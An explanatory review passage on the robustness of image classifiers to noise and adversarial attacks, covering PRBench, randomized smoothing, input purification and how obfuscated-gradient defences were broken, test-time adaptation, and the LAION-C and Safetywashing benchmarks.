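PRBench, by Zhang and colleagues, is the largest comparison of these methods, covering 229 models, seven datasets and ten network designs. Its main conclusion is that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while training on random noise gives almost no protection against attacks.

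A ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise had 94.2% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures but 0% under AutoAttack. PGD training gave 83.8% on clean pictures and 46.3% under AutoAttack. CVaR training gave 33.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack but 0% under a different gradient attack, so the PGD attack had probably missed errors.

The first half depends on the measure used. Zhang and colleagues count only pictures that a network classifies correctly when they are clean, so a network that was right about a single, very easy picture could score 100%. In uniform noise of up to 0.12 per value, a network trained with PGD scores 94.9% on this measure, and one trained on uniform noise scores 70.5%. But the two percentages refer to different sets of pictures. The PGD-trained network's score leaves out the roughly 16% of clean pictures it misclassifies, which presumably include many of the harder ones.

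Zhang and colleagues defend their choice by arguing, rightly, that a network that stays wrong in noise shouldn't get credit for being consistent. But scoring every test picture wouldn't give it that credit, because the measure Robey and colleagues use compares each answer with the true label and counts one that stays wrong as a failure.

Multiplying each noise score by clean accuracy gives the average share of noisy pictures that a network gets right, out of the whole test set. It leaves out the few pictures that a network gets wrong when clean but right in noise, so it slightly understates the total. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results are:

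| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Mild uniform noise (0.03) | Strong uniform noise (0.12) | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 93% | 45% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 93% | 66% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | Near 0% | 89% | 61% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 84% | 80% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 87% | 83% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 86% | 82% | 160 |

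In mild noise, PGD training is clearly the worse choice. The ordinary network already gets 93% right, so there is almost nothing to gain, and PGD training loses nine points. In strong noise, PGD training beats uniform-noise training by 13 to 14 points. Adversarial training makes a network's correct answers very stable in noise but lowers its clean accuracy, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much noise there is.

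The choice of training noise matters too. A network trained on Gaussian noise matches the PGD-trained network in strong uniform noise, with both getting about 80% right, and its clean accuracy is 93.3%. In Gaussian noise of strength 0.08, the Gaussian-trained network is more accurate than the PGD-trained one (86% against 81%), but at 0.12 the PGD-trained network is more accurate (77% against 66%).

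Even this comparison puts noise training at a disadvantage, because every network in it trained with changes of at most 8/255, or about 0.03, and the strong noise is nearly four times as large. A developer who expected noise of that strength would train on it, and in tests by Kireev and colleagues, well-tuned noise training beat adversarial training on noisy pictures. PRBench shows that PGD training carries over to stronger noise better than weak-noise training does, but not that PGD training is the best preparation for noise.

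PRBench also casts doubt on the benefit of CVaR, which concentrates training on the worst random losses. The share of pictures that survive at least 99% of mild noise, multiplied by clean accuracy, is about 89% for uniform-noise training and 83% for CVaR. Robey and colleagues had found CVaR ahead by nine points. Different training settings may explain the disagreement, but CVaR took 20 times as long, so its advantage would need to be more reliable to justify the extra time.

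### Trying to get both

KL-PGD and AT-PR come closer than plain PGD training to doing well on everything. KL-PGD differs from PGD training only in its search. It looks for the change that moves the network's output probabilities farthest from those on the clean picture, rather than the change that raises the loss most, and then trains on the result as usual. Zhang and colleagues included it as a diagnostic, to separate the effect of the search from that of the training loss. Of the adversarial methods in the table, it did best on clean pictures and in both kinds of noise, and it scored only 1.6 points below PGD training under AutoAttack.

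AT-PR builds on an idea from Zhao's guide to probabilistic robustness. If the aim is to lower the share of random changes that cause errors, the change with the highest loss may be the wrong one to train on, because the region of errors around it may be tiny. AT-PR therefore runs PGD from several starting points, estimates the size of the region around each error that contains only errors, and trains on the error with the largest region. It improved on PGD training on clean pictures and in noise, but KL-PGD did slightly better than AT-PR in every column of the table and took about a sixth of the training time.

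A newer method trades some robustness to attack for robustness to noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, generate adversarial examples with a gradient search that adds random noise at each step, then give slightly less weight to those with the highest loss. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method scored 80.6% in the strongest noise tested, compared with 77.0% for PGD training. Multiplying these scores by clean accuracy gives about 66% and 63%. Accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.8% with PGD training to 32.5% with the new method, a loss much larger than the three-point gain in noise.

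The improvement may not come from the weighting. In the paper's example setting, two pictures whose losses differ by 10 get weights only 1% apart. Removing the weights still lowered most of the noise scores, by up to about three points, but without repeated training runs it's hard to rule out chance.

PRBench ends with a "bold hypothesis" that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed specifically at probabilistic robustness. The KL-PGD result supports this under attack and in heavy noise. But for a camera that produces mild noise and faces no attacker, plain noise training is more accurate and takes a tenth of the time of PGD training. It also overfits less. In mild noise, the gap between training and test scores was 4.8 points after uniform-noise training and 11.4 after PGD training.

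### Letting noisy copies vote

All these methods use noise only during training. Randomized smoothing also uses it when the classifier is in operation. Earlier researchers had proposed the technique and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee that is possible without further knowledge of the network. Given any classifier f, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the picture:

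g(x) = the label c for which P[f(x + η) = c] is highest, where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the picture with an l2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. If σ is 0.25 and 99% of the copies agree, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. With several labels, a slightly larger radius is possible if the remaining votes are split: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share.

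The proof asks how much damage an attacker could do in the worst case. The attacker adds δ to the picture, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All that anyone knows about f is that it was right on a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all classifiers consistent with this, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even that classifier gives the old label to a share

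Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the moved cloud. In the example, a change of length 0.25 can reduce the vote from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of 0.5 can reduce it to 63%. At 0.58 the vote may be tied. This is the half-space formula again, but it now gives a minimum safe distance for the vote instead of an estimate of how close an error is.

For the panda photograph, a search found an error at a distance of only 0.024. By the formula, a vote among the noisy copies, using the same network, would be safe up to about 0.25, ten times as far. An attacker can move a single picture into the nearby errors, but those errors take up too little space for the attacker to move half of the noisy copies into them.

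Noise training alone can't give this protection, because it reduces only the volume of errors around a picture. A network used in the ordinary way answers once, for one exact picture that the attacker chooses. With voting, the answer depends on the volume of errors instead. Cohen and colleagues also prove that voting changes nothing if the boundary is perfectly flat. Its benefit comes from boundaries that bend towards the picture.

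Two results with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet illustrate the difference. Rusak and colleagues trained a network on Gaussian noise, and it kept 49.0% accuracy against attacks of length 0.12, though stronger attacks might have lowered that. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was provably right on 49% of pictures against every change of length up to 0.5. The comparison is rough because the networks trained on different levels of noise.

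Voting doesn't work without noise training either, because an ordinary network wasn't trained on pictures as noisy as those it would have to vote on. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for smoothing with uniform noise, which gives guarantees in the l1 norm, the sum of all the absolute changes to pixel values. At a radius of 0.5, the answer was both correct and guaranteed for 10.2% of pictures without noise training, about what guessing would give, and for 69.8% with it.

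### What a certificate costs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

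The guarantee can therefore fail, but with a probability of at most 0.1% for each picture. In the example, if 99% of 100,000 copies agree, allowing for sampling error shortens the radius only from 0.58 to about 0.57. With 100 copies, even a unanimous vote would guarantee a radius of just 0.38. With 100,000, the radius can't exceed about 4σ, however good the network is.

On a 2018 graphics card, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Getting an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain, rather than give a wrong answer, by pushing the vote close to a tie.

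The larger cost is accuracy. Heavier noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, each with the best of the noise levels they tried:

| l2 radius | σ | Accuracy on clean pictures | Provably correct within the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

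A change with an l2 length of 1 can turn one value from black to white, or shift 1,000 values by eight brightness steps each. Changing every value in an ImageNet picture by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 12, far outside any radius in the table. Classifiers can tolerate heavier noise on larger pictures, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so the radius can grow with resolution. But the l2 length of a change spread over all the pixels grows too, so the protection per pixel stays about the same.

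Zhao classes smoothing as a worst-case method rather than a probabilistic one, even though it uses random noise, because its purpose is to certify a radius within which no change to a picture can alter the classifier's answer. The certificate is of little use against natural noise, which usually moves a picture much farther than 0.58. A smoothed classifier must still be accurate in Gaussian noise of strength σ, or its votes would be split. It is probably also weak in fog, like other networks trained on noise, and the certificate does not show this.

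Researchers have adapted smoothing to some naturally occurring changes. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites work that certifies predictions against rotations and shifts, and also work on poisoned training data and on groups of cooperating agents. Certifying against rotation, for example, requires votes on randomly rotated copies of the input instead of noisy ones, and the guarantee then covers a range of angles.

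### Certified results since 2019

The accuracies in the table are from 2019, and later methods have improved both accuracy and speed. Laplace-bridged smoothing calculates approximately how noise spreads through a network, which replaces much of the sampling. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it certified more images than standard smoothing and was nearly ten times as fast.

Smoothing has also been applied beyond images. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses it on a language model that detects break-ins in network traffic. The model's robustness to simulated attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy, which the paper takes as a sign that the certificates are conservative. But part of the gap arises because the attack figure, as in PRBench, counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, while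 certified accuracy counts all inputs. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so stronger ones might narrow the gap.

The main alternative to smoothing limits how fast a network's output can change. If moving the input by a distance d can change the score by at most K·d, then a two-class prediction with a score of s is safe within a distance of s/K. The smallest such K is the network's Lipschitz constant. This method needs no noise or voting, and its guarantee is certain instead of 99.9% likely. But multiplying the limits for all the layers usually gives a K far larger than the network's Lipschitz constant, which makes the guaranteed radius too small to be useful. Networks built to avoid this problem used to be small, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer, and did poorly on ImageNet.

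Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach up to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Their network mixes features with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect lists of numbers without changing the distances between them. It combines information from different parts of the picture by shifting some features sideways or up and down. They chose shifts because they proved that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only convolutions of the relevant type that preserve distances exactly. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 was up to 8% better than for earlier networks of this kind, and it was still rising with network size.

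## Cleaning inputs and adapting models at test time

Apart from the vote in randomized smoothing, the defences described so far all change how a network learns. A developer who can't retrain a classifier can still clean each picture before the classifier receives it, or adapt the classifier to the pictures that arrive. Researchers have tried cleaning mostly against attacks and adaptation mostly against natural noise.

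### Compressing, smoothing and cropping

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways to clean a picture. Adversarial changes are small and depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, so discarding or moving fine detail might destroy them while leaving the object recognisable.

- JPEG compression rounds off fine patterns.
- Bit-depth reduction leaves each colour value only eight possible levels.
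- Random cropping cuts 30 pieces out of the picture, enlarges them and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Total-variation smoothing drops half the pixels at random and rebuilds the picture from the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs.

Total-variation smoothing looks for the picture z that minimises

(distance between z and x on the pixels it kept) + λ · TV(z)

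where x is the original picture and TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A larger λ gives a smoother picture.

Without cleaning, the attacks fooled a ResNet-50 on nearly every ImageNet picture. Random cropping raised the network's accuracy on attacked pictures to 40–60%, and total-variation smoothing or quilting raised it to 30–40%. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures was 76%, so cropping seemed to recover more than half of the lost accuracy.

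But in these tests the attacker knew everything about the classifier and nothing about the cleaning step. There is no particular reason to expect an attack designed without regard to compression to survive it. Guo and colleagues expected their best methods to hold up against a better-informed attacker too, because the cleaning was random and had no usable gradient. In bit-depth reduction, for example, a tiny change to a colour value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the image.

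### Hidden gradients

A missing gradient makes a model's errors harder to find but does not remove them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, with no larger changes to the inputs than the original papers had allowed.

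A cleaned picture looks much like the original, so an attacker can run the real cleaning step but calculate the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. If the cleaning is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Both shortcuts give only approximate directions, but over many small steps these are good enough for the attack to work.

This attack reduced accuracy with the strongest transformations from Guo and colleagues to 0%, even at the smallest perturbation size in the original tests. Another defence resized each picture at random and padded its edges. Its designers had called a thorough attack on the randomness "computationally impossible", and the classifier had kept 32.8% accuracy against their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten random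 draws. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

### What a cheap noise test can show

The broken defences that failed Ford and colleagues' noise test were JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction, total-variation smoothing, random resizing and padding, and two other cleaning methods. By the flat-boundary formula, a defence that doubled the distance to the nearest error would cut a 1% error rate in noise to about two in a million. If the rate doesn't fall at all, the boundary probably hasn't moved, and the attacks must have failed for some other reason. The test uses no gradients, so a defence can't pass it by hiding them.

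Failing the test is only a warning, as the adversarially trained MNIST network showed. A pass is even weaker evidence, because networks trained on random noise pass easily and have almost no protection against strong attacks. Ford and colleagues ran the test on defences they already knew to be broken, so their results don't show how often a good defence would fail it.

Other quick checks have similar limits. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of hidden gradients, such as random guessing finding errors where a gradient attack finds none, but cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) report in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it nevertheless became common to treat a defence with none of these signs as sound, even though some such defences do have hidden gradients. Failing the noise test or the checklist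 is a good reason to reject a paper's claims early, but accepting them requires an attack designed around how the defence works.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, made cleaning look promising again. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, uses such a model as follows:

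1. Add Gaussian noise to the incoming picture x, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · η. Here η is random noise and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise in small steps, most of which also use fresh random numbers.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that as the noise increases, the distribution of attacked pictures gets closer to that of clean ones. The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack without also removing the object. On CIFAR-10 they used noise with a standard deviation of roughly 0.17 relative to the picture, several times the 0.03 by which an attacker could change each pixel value.

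The first results were better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-50 scored 40.93% with DiffPure, three points more than the best adversarially trained one. DiffPure can also be used without knowing what the attack will be. A network trained against l-infinity attacks scored 49.0% against them but only 4.8% against an attack that slightly warps the picture, while DiffPure scored 70.0% and 55.0% against the same two attacks.

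When Nie and colleagues removed the noise with a procedure that had no random steps, clean accuracy rose slightly, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They took this as a sign that randomness protects the classifier. In hindsight, it could also mean that the randomness had kept the attack from working properly.

### How the estimates fell

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the first tests of diffusion-based purification had used poor gradients. Calculating gradients through every denoising step takes more memory than most researchers have, so Nie and colleagues had used a numerical method that needs less. Lee and Kim instead approximated the process with fewer steps and calculated the gradients directly. Under their attack, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.84%. The accuracy of GDMP, a similar purifier,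 fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and that of DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.18% to zero. AutoAttack, the usual standard, is poorly suited to randomised defences, and with the same gradients it left DiffPure's accuracy higher, at 63.60%.

How much of the remaining 46.84% is genuine robustness depends on what the attacker may know. An attacker usually knows how a defence draws its random numbers but not which ones it will draw. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, used the same random numbers in the attack and the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.7%, compared with 71.9% when the numbers varied and the attacker didn't average over them. Another group had reported 16.8% under similar conditions. Liu and Wei count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness and attribute the rest to misleading gradients.

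A deployed purifier can keep its random numbers secret, but secrecy helps little against an attacker who can try again. If an altered picture fools the classifier in 40% of random draws, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 92% of the time. Randomized smoothing doesn't have this weakness, because its certificate covers the vote over all draws. Researchers have used diffusion models to clean the noisy copies of the picture before that vote.

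Liu and Wei also found that purification doesn't bring an attacked picture back to the original. On CIFAR-10, the attack moved pictures an average l2 distance of 1.08 from the originals, and after purification they were 3.64 away. Purification seems to protect the classifier by shrinking the distances between altered copies of a picture. With the random numbers fixed, the radius of a set of altered copies shrank from 1.00 to 0.24, so the classifier received nearly the same picture whichever copy went in. Heavier noise shrank the set more and gave more robustness. After 10 noise steps, random changes kept 55% of their length and accuracy under attack was 0.1%, while after 150 steps they kept 20% and accuracy was 35.3%.

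Designers of newer purifiers accept that the early figures were too high. *FlowPure* (2025) says the robustness of diffusion purification is "frequently overestimated" and credits the DiffHammer attack with finding more of the errors.

### One attack for many purifiers

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps a defender to hide which purifier is in use or to switch between several at random. They prepared attacks against one small diffusion purifier and applied them unchanged to eight others: two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion methods. The attacks changed each input value by at most 4/255.

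Under these attacks, the classifier misread 58.0% to 96.2% of pictures, depending on the purifier. The paper's average of 80.4% includes the classifier with no purifier; the average across the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. When an ordinary attack was designed against the classifier alone, the classifier misread about 16% of pictures after purification, so the purifiers do protect against attackers who ignore them. The purifiers caused some of these errors themselves, because they made the classifier misread 2% to 13% of unattacked pictures.

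Attacks that survive a strong purifier tend to survive weak ones too, but attacks prepared against a simple averaging filter succeeded against DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, probably because they relied on detail that a diffusion model removes.

All eight systems used the same ResNet-50 behind the purifier, and the attacker knew it. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the purifier offers little protection. It does not show that a completely secret system is open to attack. Adversarially trained classifiers shared far fewer weaknesses, and attacks prepared against one fooled another only 5.8% of the time on average. However, those classifiers also differed in design, while the purified systems did not.

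### Purifiers in noise and fog

Nie and colleagues warned that DiffPure couldn't handle colour corruptions and was too slow for real-time use. In *Back to the Source*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested it on a wider range of natural corruptions, at the most severe level of ImageNet-C, and it made all five classifiers less accurate. A ResNet-50 fell from 18.7% to 16.8%, and the most accurate of the five, a ConvNeXt-B, fell from 45.6% to 32.7%.

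They proposed a variant for corruptions, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA). At every denoising step, DDA compares blurred versions of the generated image and the input, then adjusts the generated image to reduce the difference, which preserves the object's overall shape. The classifier then labels both the input and the cleaned image, and DDA averages its confidence in each label across the two. This raised the ResNet-50's accuracy to 29.7% and the ConvNeXt-B's to 49.4%.

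Results by corruption come from Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringTTA*, who tested a ResNet-50 on 500 pictures for each type at the highest severity:

| Pictures | No cleaning | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 5.0% | 50.4% |
| Shot noise | 8.2% | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 24.6% | 47.8% |
| JPEG compression | 43.2% | 43.2% | 50.2% |
| Blur from poor focus | 12.0% | 2.0% | 12.4% |
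| Frost | 20.8% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 1.6% | 18.6% |
| Low contrast | 3.0% | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| All 15 corruptions | 18.4% | 12.9% | 31.1% |

DDA's gains follow the split between fine detail and broad shading that Yin and colleagues found for training on noise. It helps greatly against noise but not against fog or low contrast. It preserves the low frequencies of the input, so it also preserves any corruption there and sometimes strengthens it. In one example, a classifier labeled a frosted picture of a fire salamander as a garden spider, though the correct label was still among its top five. After DDA turned the frost into sharper lines, the classifier chose "spider web", and the correct label was no longer in the top 25.

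Yu and colleagues tried to correct this by cleaning four copies in parallel and favouring the copies on which the classifier became more certain of one of its original candidates. The average rose by only half a point, which could be chance because they used so few pictures and a single run.

DiffPure would have failed the noise test of Ford and colleagues, since it brought no gain in Gaussian noise. *GDA* (2024), which presents another diffusion method for corruptions, similarly reports that DiffPure lowered accuracy on the noise corruptions from 23.6% to 17.0%. This is probably because DiffPure removes only as much noise as it adds. With the usual settings it adds noise with a σ of about 0.26 to an ImageNet picture, but the heaviest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C already has a σ of 0.38, so much of it remains. DiffPure does have some resistance to attack, judging by the 23.7% on CIFAR-10,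 so here too failing the noise test is a reason to doubt a defence but doesn't prove that it is useless against attacks. DDA would pass the same test easily, but that wouldn't show how well it resists an attacker.

### Adjusting the model to incoming pictures

Test-time adaptation usually changes the model instead of the image. The simplest form updates the means and variances used in batch normalisation, which a network normally keeps fixed after training. Fog or noise changes the true values, so the rescaling is wrong and the error passes to every later layer.

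In 2020 Steffen Schneider and colleagues recalculated the averages on the incoming pictures. For each feature, they combined the training average μₛ with the average μₜ of a batch of n new pictures:

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

N sets how much weight to give the training data, and the spread is adjusted the same way. The method needs no labels or further training. It lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2, and that of a network trained with much stronger data augmentation from 53.6 to 45.4. Few methods that changed only the training had achieved as much.

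Tent, from the same year, goes a step further. It also adjusts the scale and offset that follow each normalisation, so as to lower the entropy of the predictions:

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability the network gives to label c. Entropy is low when the network is confident. On clean pictures confident answers are more often right, so making the network more confident on corrupted ones tends to make it more accurate. Tent's average error on ImageNet-C was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recalculated averages alone.

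Both methods depend on which pictures are in the same batch. According to Gao and colleagues, Tent gets worse when batches are small, when similar pictures arrive in a row and when a batch mixes several corruptions. The averages of a batch containing only dogs reflect the dogs as well as the weather. Tent also keeps its adjustments from one batch to the next, so mistakes can build up. A network that is wrong at first may become more certain of the wrong answer.

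The MEMO method does not depend on batches. It makes several altered copies of one picture, adjusts the network to give a confident answer across them, and then resets the network. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, MEMO raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 18.7% to 24.7% but lowered accuracy for three of the four newer classifiers. DDA also treats each picture separately, but it needs no reset because it never changes the classifier.

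### When some of the pictures are hostile

Benchmarks for test-time adaptation use batches that no attacker has tampered with. Suppose an attacker supplies 10 of the 200 pictures in a batch, designed to raise one feature's response 20 units above normal. The batch average for that feature then rises by one unit, and the network rescales the feature wrongly for all 200 pictures.

Tong Wu and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2023. A small share of malicious pictures made networks misclassify unaltered pictures in the same batch, and the attack worked against six adaptation methods. A network that does not adapt at test time labels each picture independently, so an attacker can affect only the pictures they alter.

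Unlike fog, an attacker can adapt to a purifier or to recalculated averages, so a good score on ImageNet-C can't replace testing with an attack designed for the defence. Defences that resist attack also have to be tested on natural noise, as DiffPure's 1.6% in fog shows.

Attacks on test-time adaptation may be less of a danger in practice than the first experiments suggested. Yongyi Su and colleagues argued in 2024 that earlier attacks assumed too much, such as that the attacker could see other users' pictures. Under more realistic conditions, they found that adaptation methods were more robust than researchers had believed, though still open to attack.

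A developer can also limit the damage by raising N in the formula above. If N equals the batch size, the attacker's 10 pictures move the average by half a unit instead of one. But this also halves the correction for real fog, because the formula reduces any shift in the average by the same proportion, whatever caused it.

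## What training on web-scale data changed

Most of the networks described so far were trained on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, where nearly all the pictures are clean, so heavy blur and noise were new to them at test time. Developers train many newer models on hundreds of millions or even billions of pictures collected from the web with little filtering. These include many out-of-focus snapshots, grainy night photographs and repeatedly compressed files. A web-trained model's training data therefore already covers much of the corruption in ImageNet-C, and its score on that test is poor evidence of how well it handles anything unfamiliar.

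In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures that many models have trained on, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. CLIP does much better on ImageNet-C than networks trained only on ImageNet, but this may be partly because the test resembles CLIP's training data more closely. Li and colleagues cite similar findings for drawings and other renditions, which also overlap with LAION.

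### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C, the benchmark they built as a replacement, uses distortions so artificial that they should be rare even among billions of web pictures:

- Mosaic: small photographs of a similar colour replace the picture's tiles.
- Vertical lines: short, bent line segments redraw the picture, each in the average colour of the area it covers.
- Glitched: random regions slide sideways and the colour channels drift apart, as on a faulty screen.
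- Luminance checkerboard: the squares of a 14-by-14 grid become alternately lighter and darker.
- Geometric shapes: between 150 and 1,000 circles, stars and other shapes cover the picture.
- Stickers: between 100 and 1,200 small patches from other photographs cover it.

Each distortion has five levels of severity. Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and bottle, and picked 273 pictures for each broad class. Applying every distortion at every level to these pictures produces about 131,000 test pictures. At the highest level, the shapes hide 93% of the object on average and the stickers hide 92%.

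To measure how unfamiliar the pictures are, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of the features a network extracts from two sets of pictures. With features from a CLIP network, the distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. The ImageNet-C figure is hard to interpret alone, because even undistorted ImageNet pictures would be some distance from LAION.

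Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, and Li and colleagues also take this as evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to the models. This argument is weaker, because a boat with 92% of its surface under stickers is hard to recognise no matter how many such pictures a model has seen.

They tested 58 image classifiers and two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracies for some of them, averaged over the five levels. EVA-G and EVA-02-L are large vision transformers with web-scale training, and the ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet alone:

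| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| EVA-02-L | 53.6% | 58.2% | 78.2% | 93.6% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.0% | 46.2% | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 50.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
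| Best person | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average person | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

LAION-C separates models much better than older benchmarks do. Across nine models pretrained on LAION, scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common tests of unfamiliar pictures. But ImageNet-C is still informative. Among 40 of the better models, it and LAION-C had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66, so they agreed on which of two models was better about 83% of the time.

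The newest models in the study date from 2024. Developers have since replaced both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with far stronger models, so the scores are a minimum for what models can achieve now.

### People and models on the same pictures

The human figures come from 19 students who sat in a dark cabin and classified 600 pictures each. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a small bonus for every block in which they did well.

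A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of every model on distorted pictures. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people, and they call this a paradigm shift. The table supports the claim on average, but the lead comes entirely from three distortions (checkerboard, shapes and stickers), on which EVA-02-L averaged 70.2% and the best people 46.5%. On mosaics, vertical lines and glitches, EVA-02-L averaged 63.3% and the best people 64.0%.

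The "best person" score of 55.2% combines the top scores of different people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. Each top score comes from a group of about six, and a larger group would probably have produced a higher one. People might also do better with more than 2.5 seconds, at least when most of the object is hidden.

Models and people don't seem to solve the task in the same way. Li and colleagues compared their mistakes using a measure that is 1 when two observers fail on exactly the same pictures and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. Between models and people, it stayed below about 0.45. Li and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the background when stickers cover almost all of the object. A strip of water between the stickers might suggest a boat, for example. That clue is legitimate in this test, but it would fail for a boat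 on a trailer.

### Attacks and general capability

Web-scale training has not made models hard to attack. Ordinary CLIP, as noted earlier, scored 0% under AutoAttack.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for the same difference across many models. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks mainly measure general capability, since a developer could then pass off any better model as progress on safety. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. For 26 chat models, they built a score:

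1. Collect each model's results on a dozen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescale every benchmark to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the direction in which the models' results differ most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation.
3. Take a model's position along this direction as its capability score.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on a safety benchmark.

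They give correlations as percentages, with 100% for identical rankings. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. The results for robustness were:

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (difficult unaltered photographs) | 97.9% |
| PGD attack on ImageNet, radius 8/255 | −41.8% |
| ANLI (questions that people wrote to fool earlier language models) | 81.5% |
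| AdvGLUE (typing errors, paraphrases and distracting sentences) | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ (similar changes, found with stronger attacks) | 45.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% |
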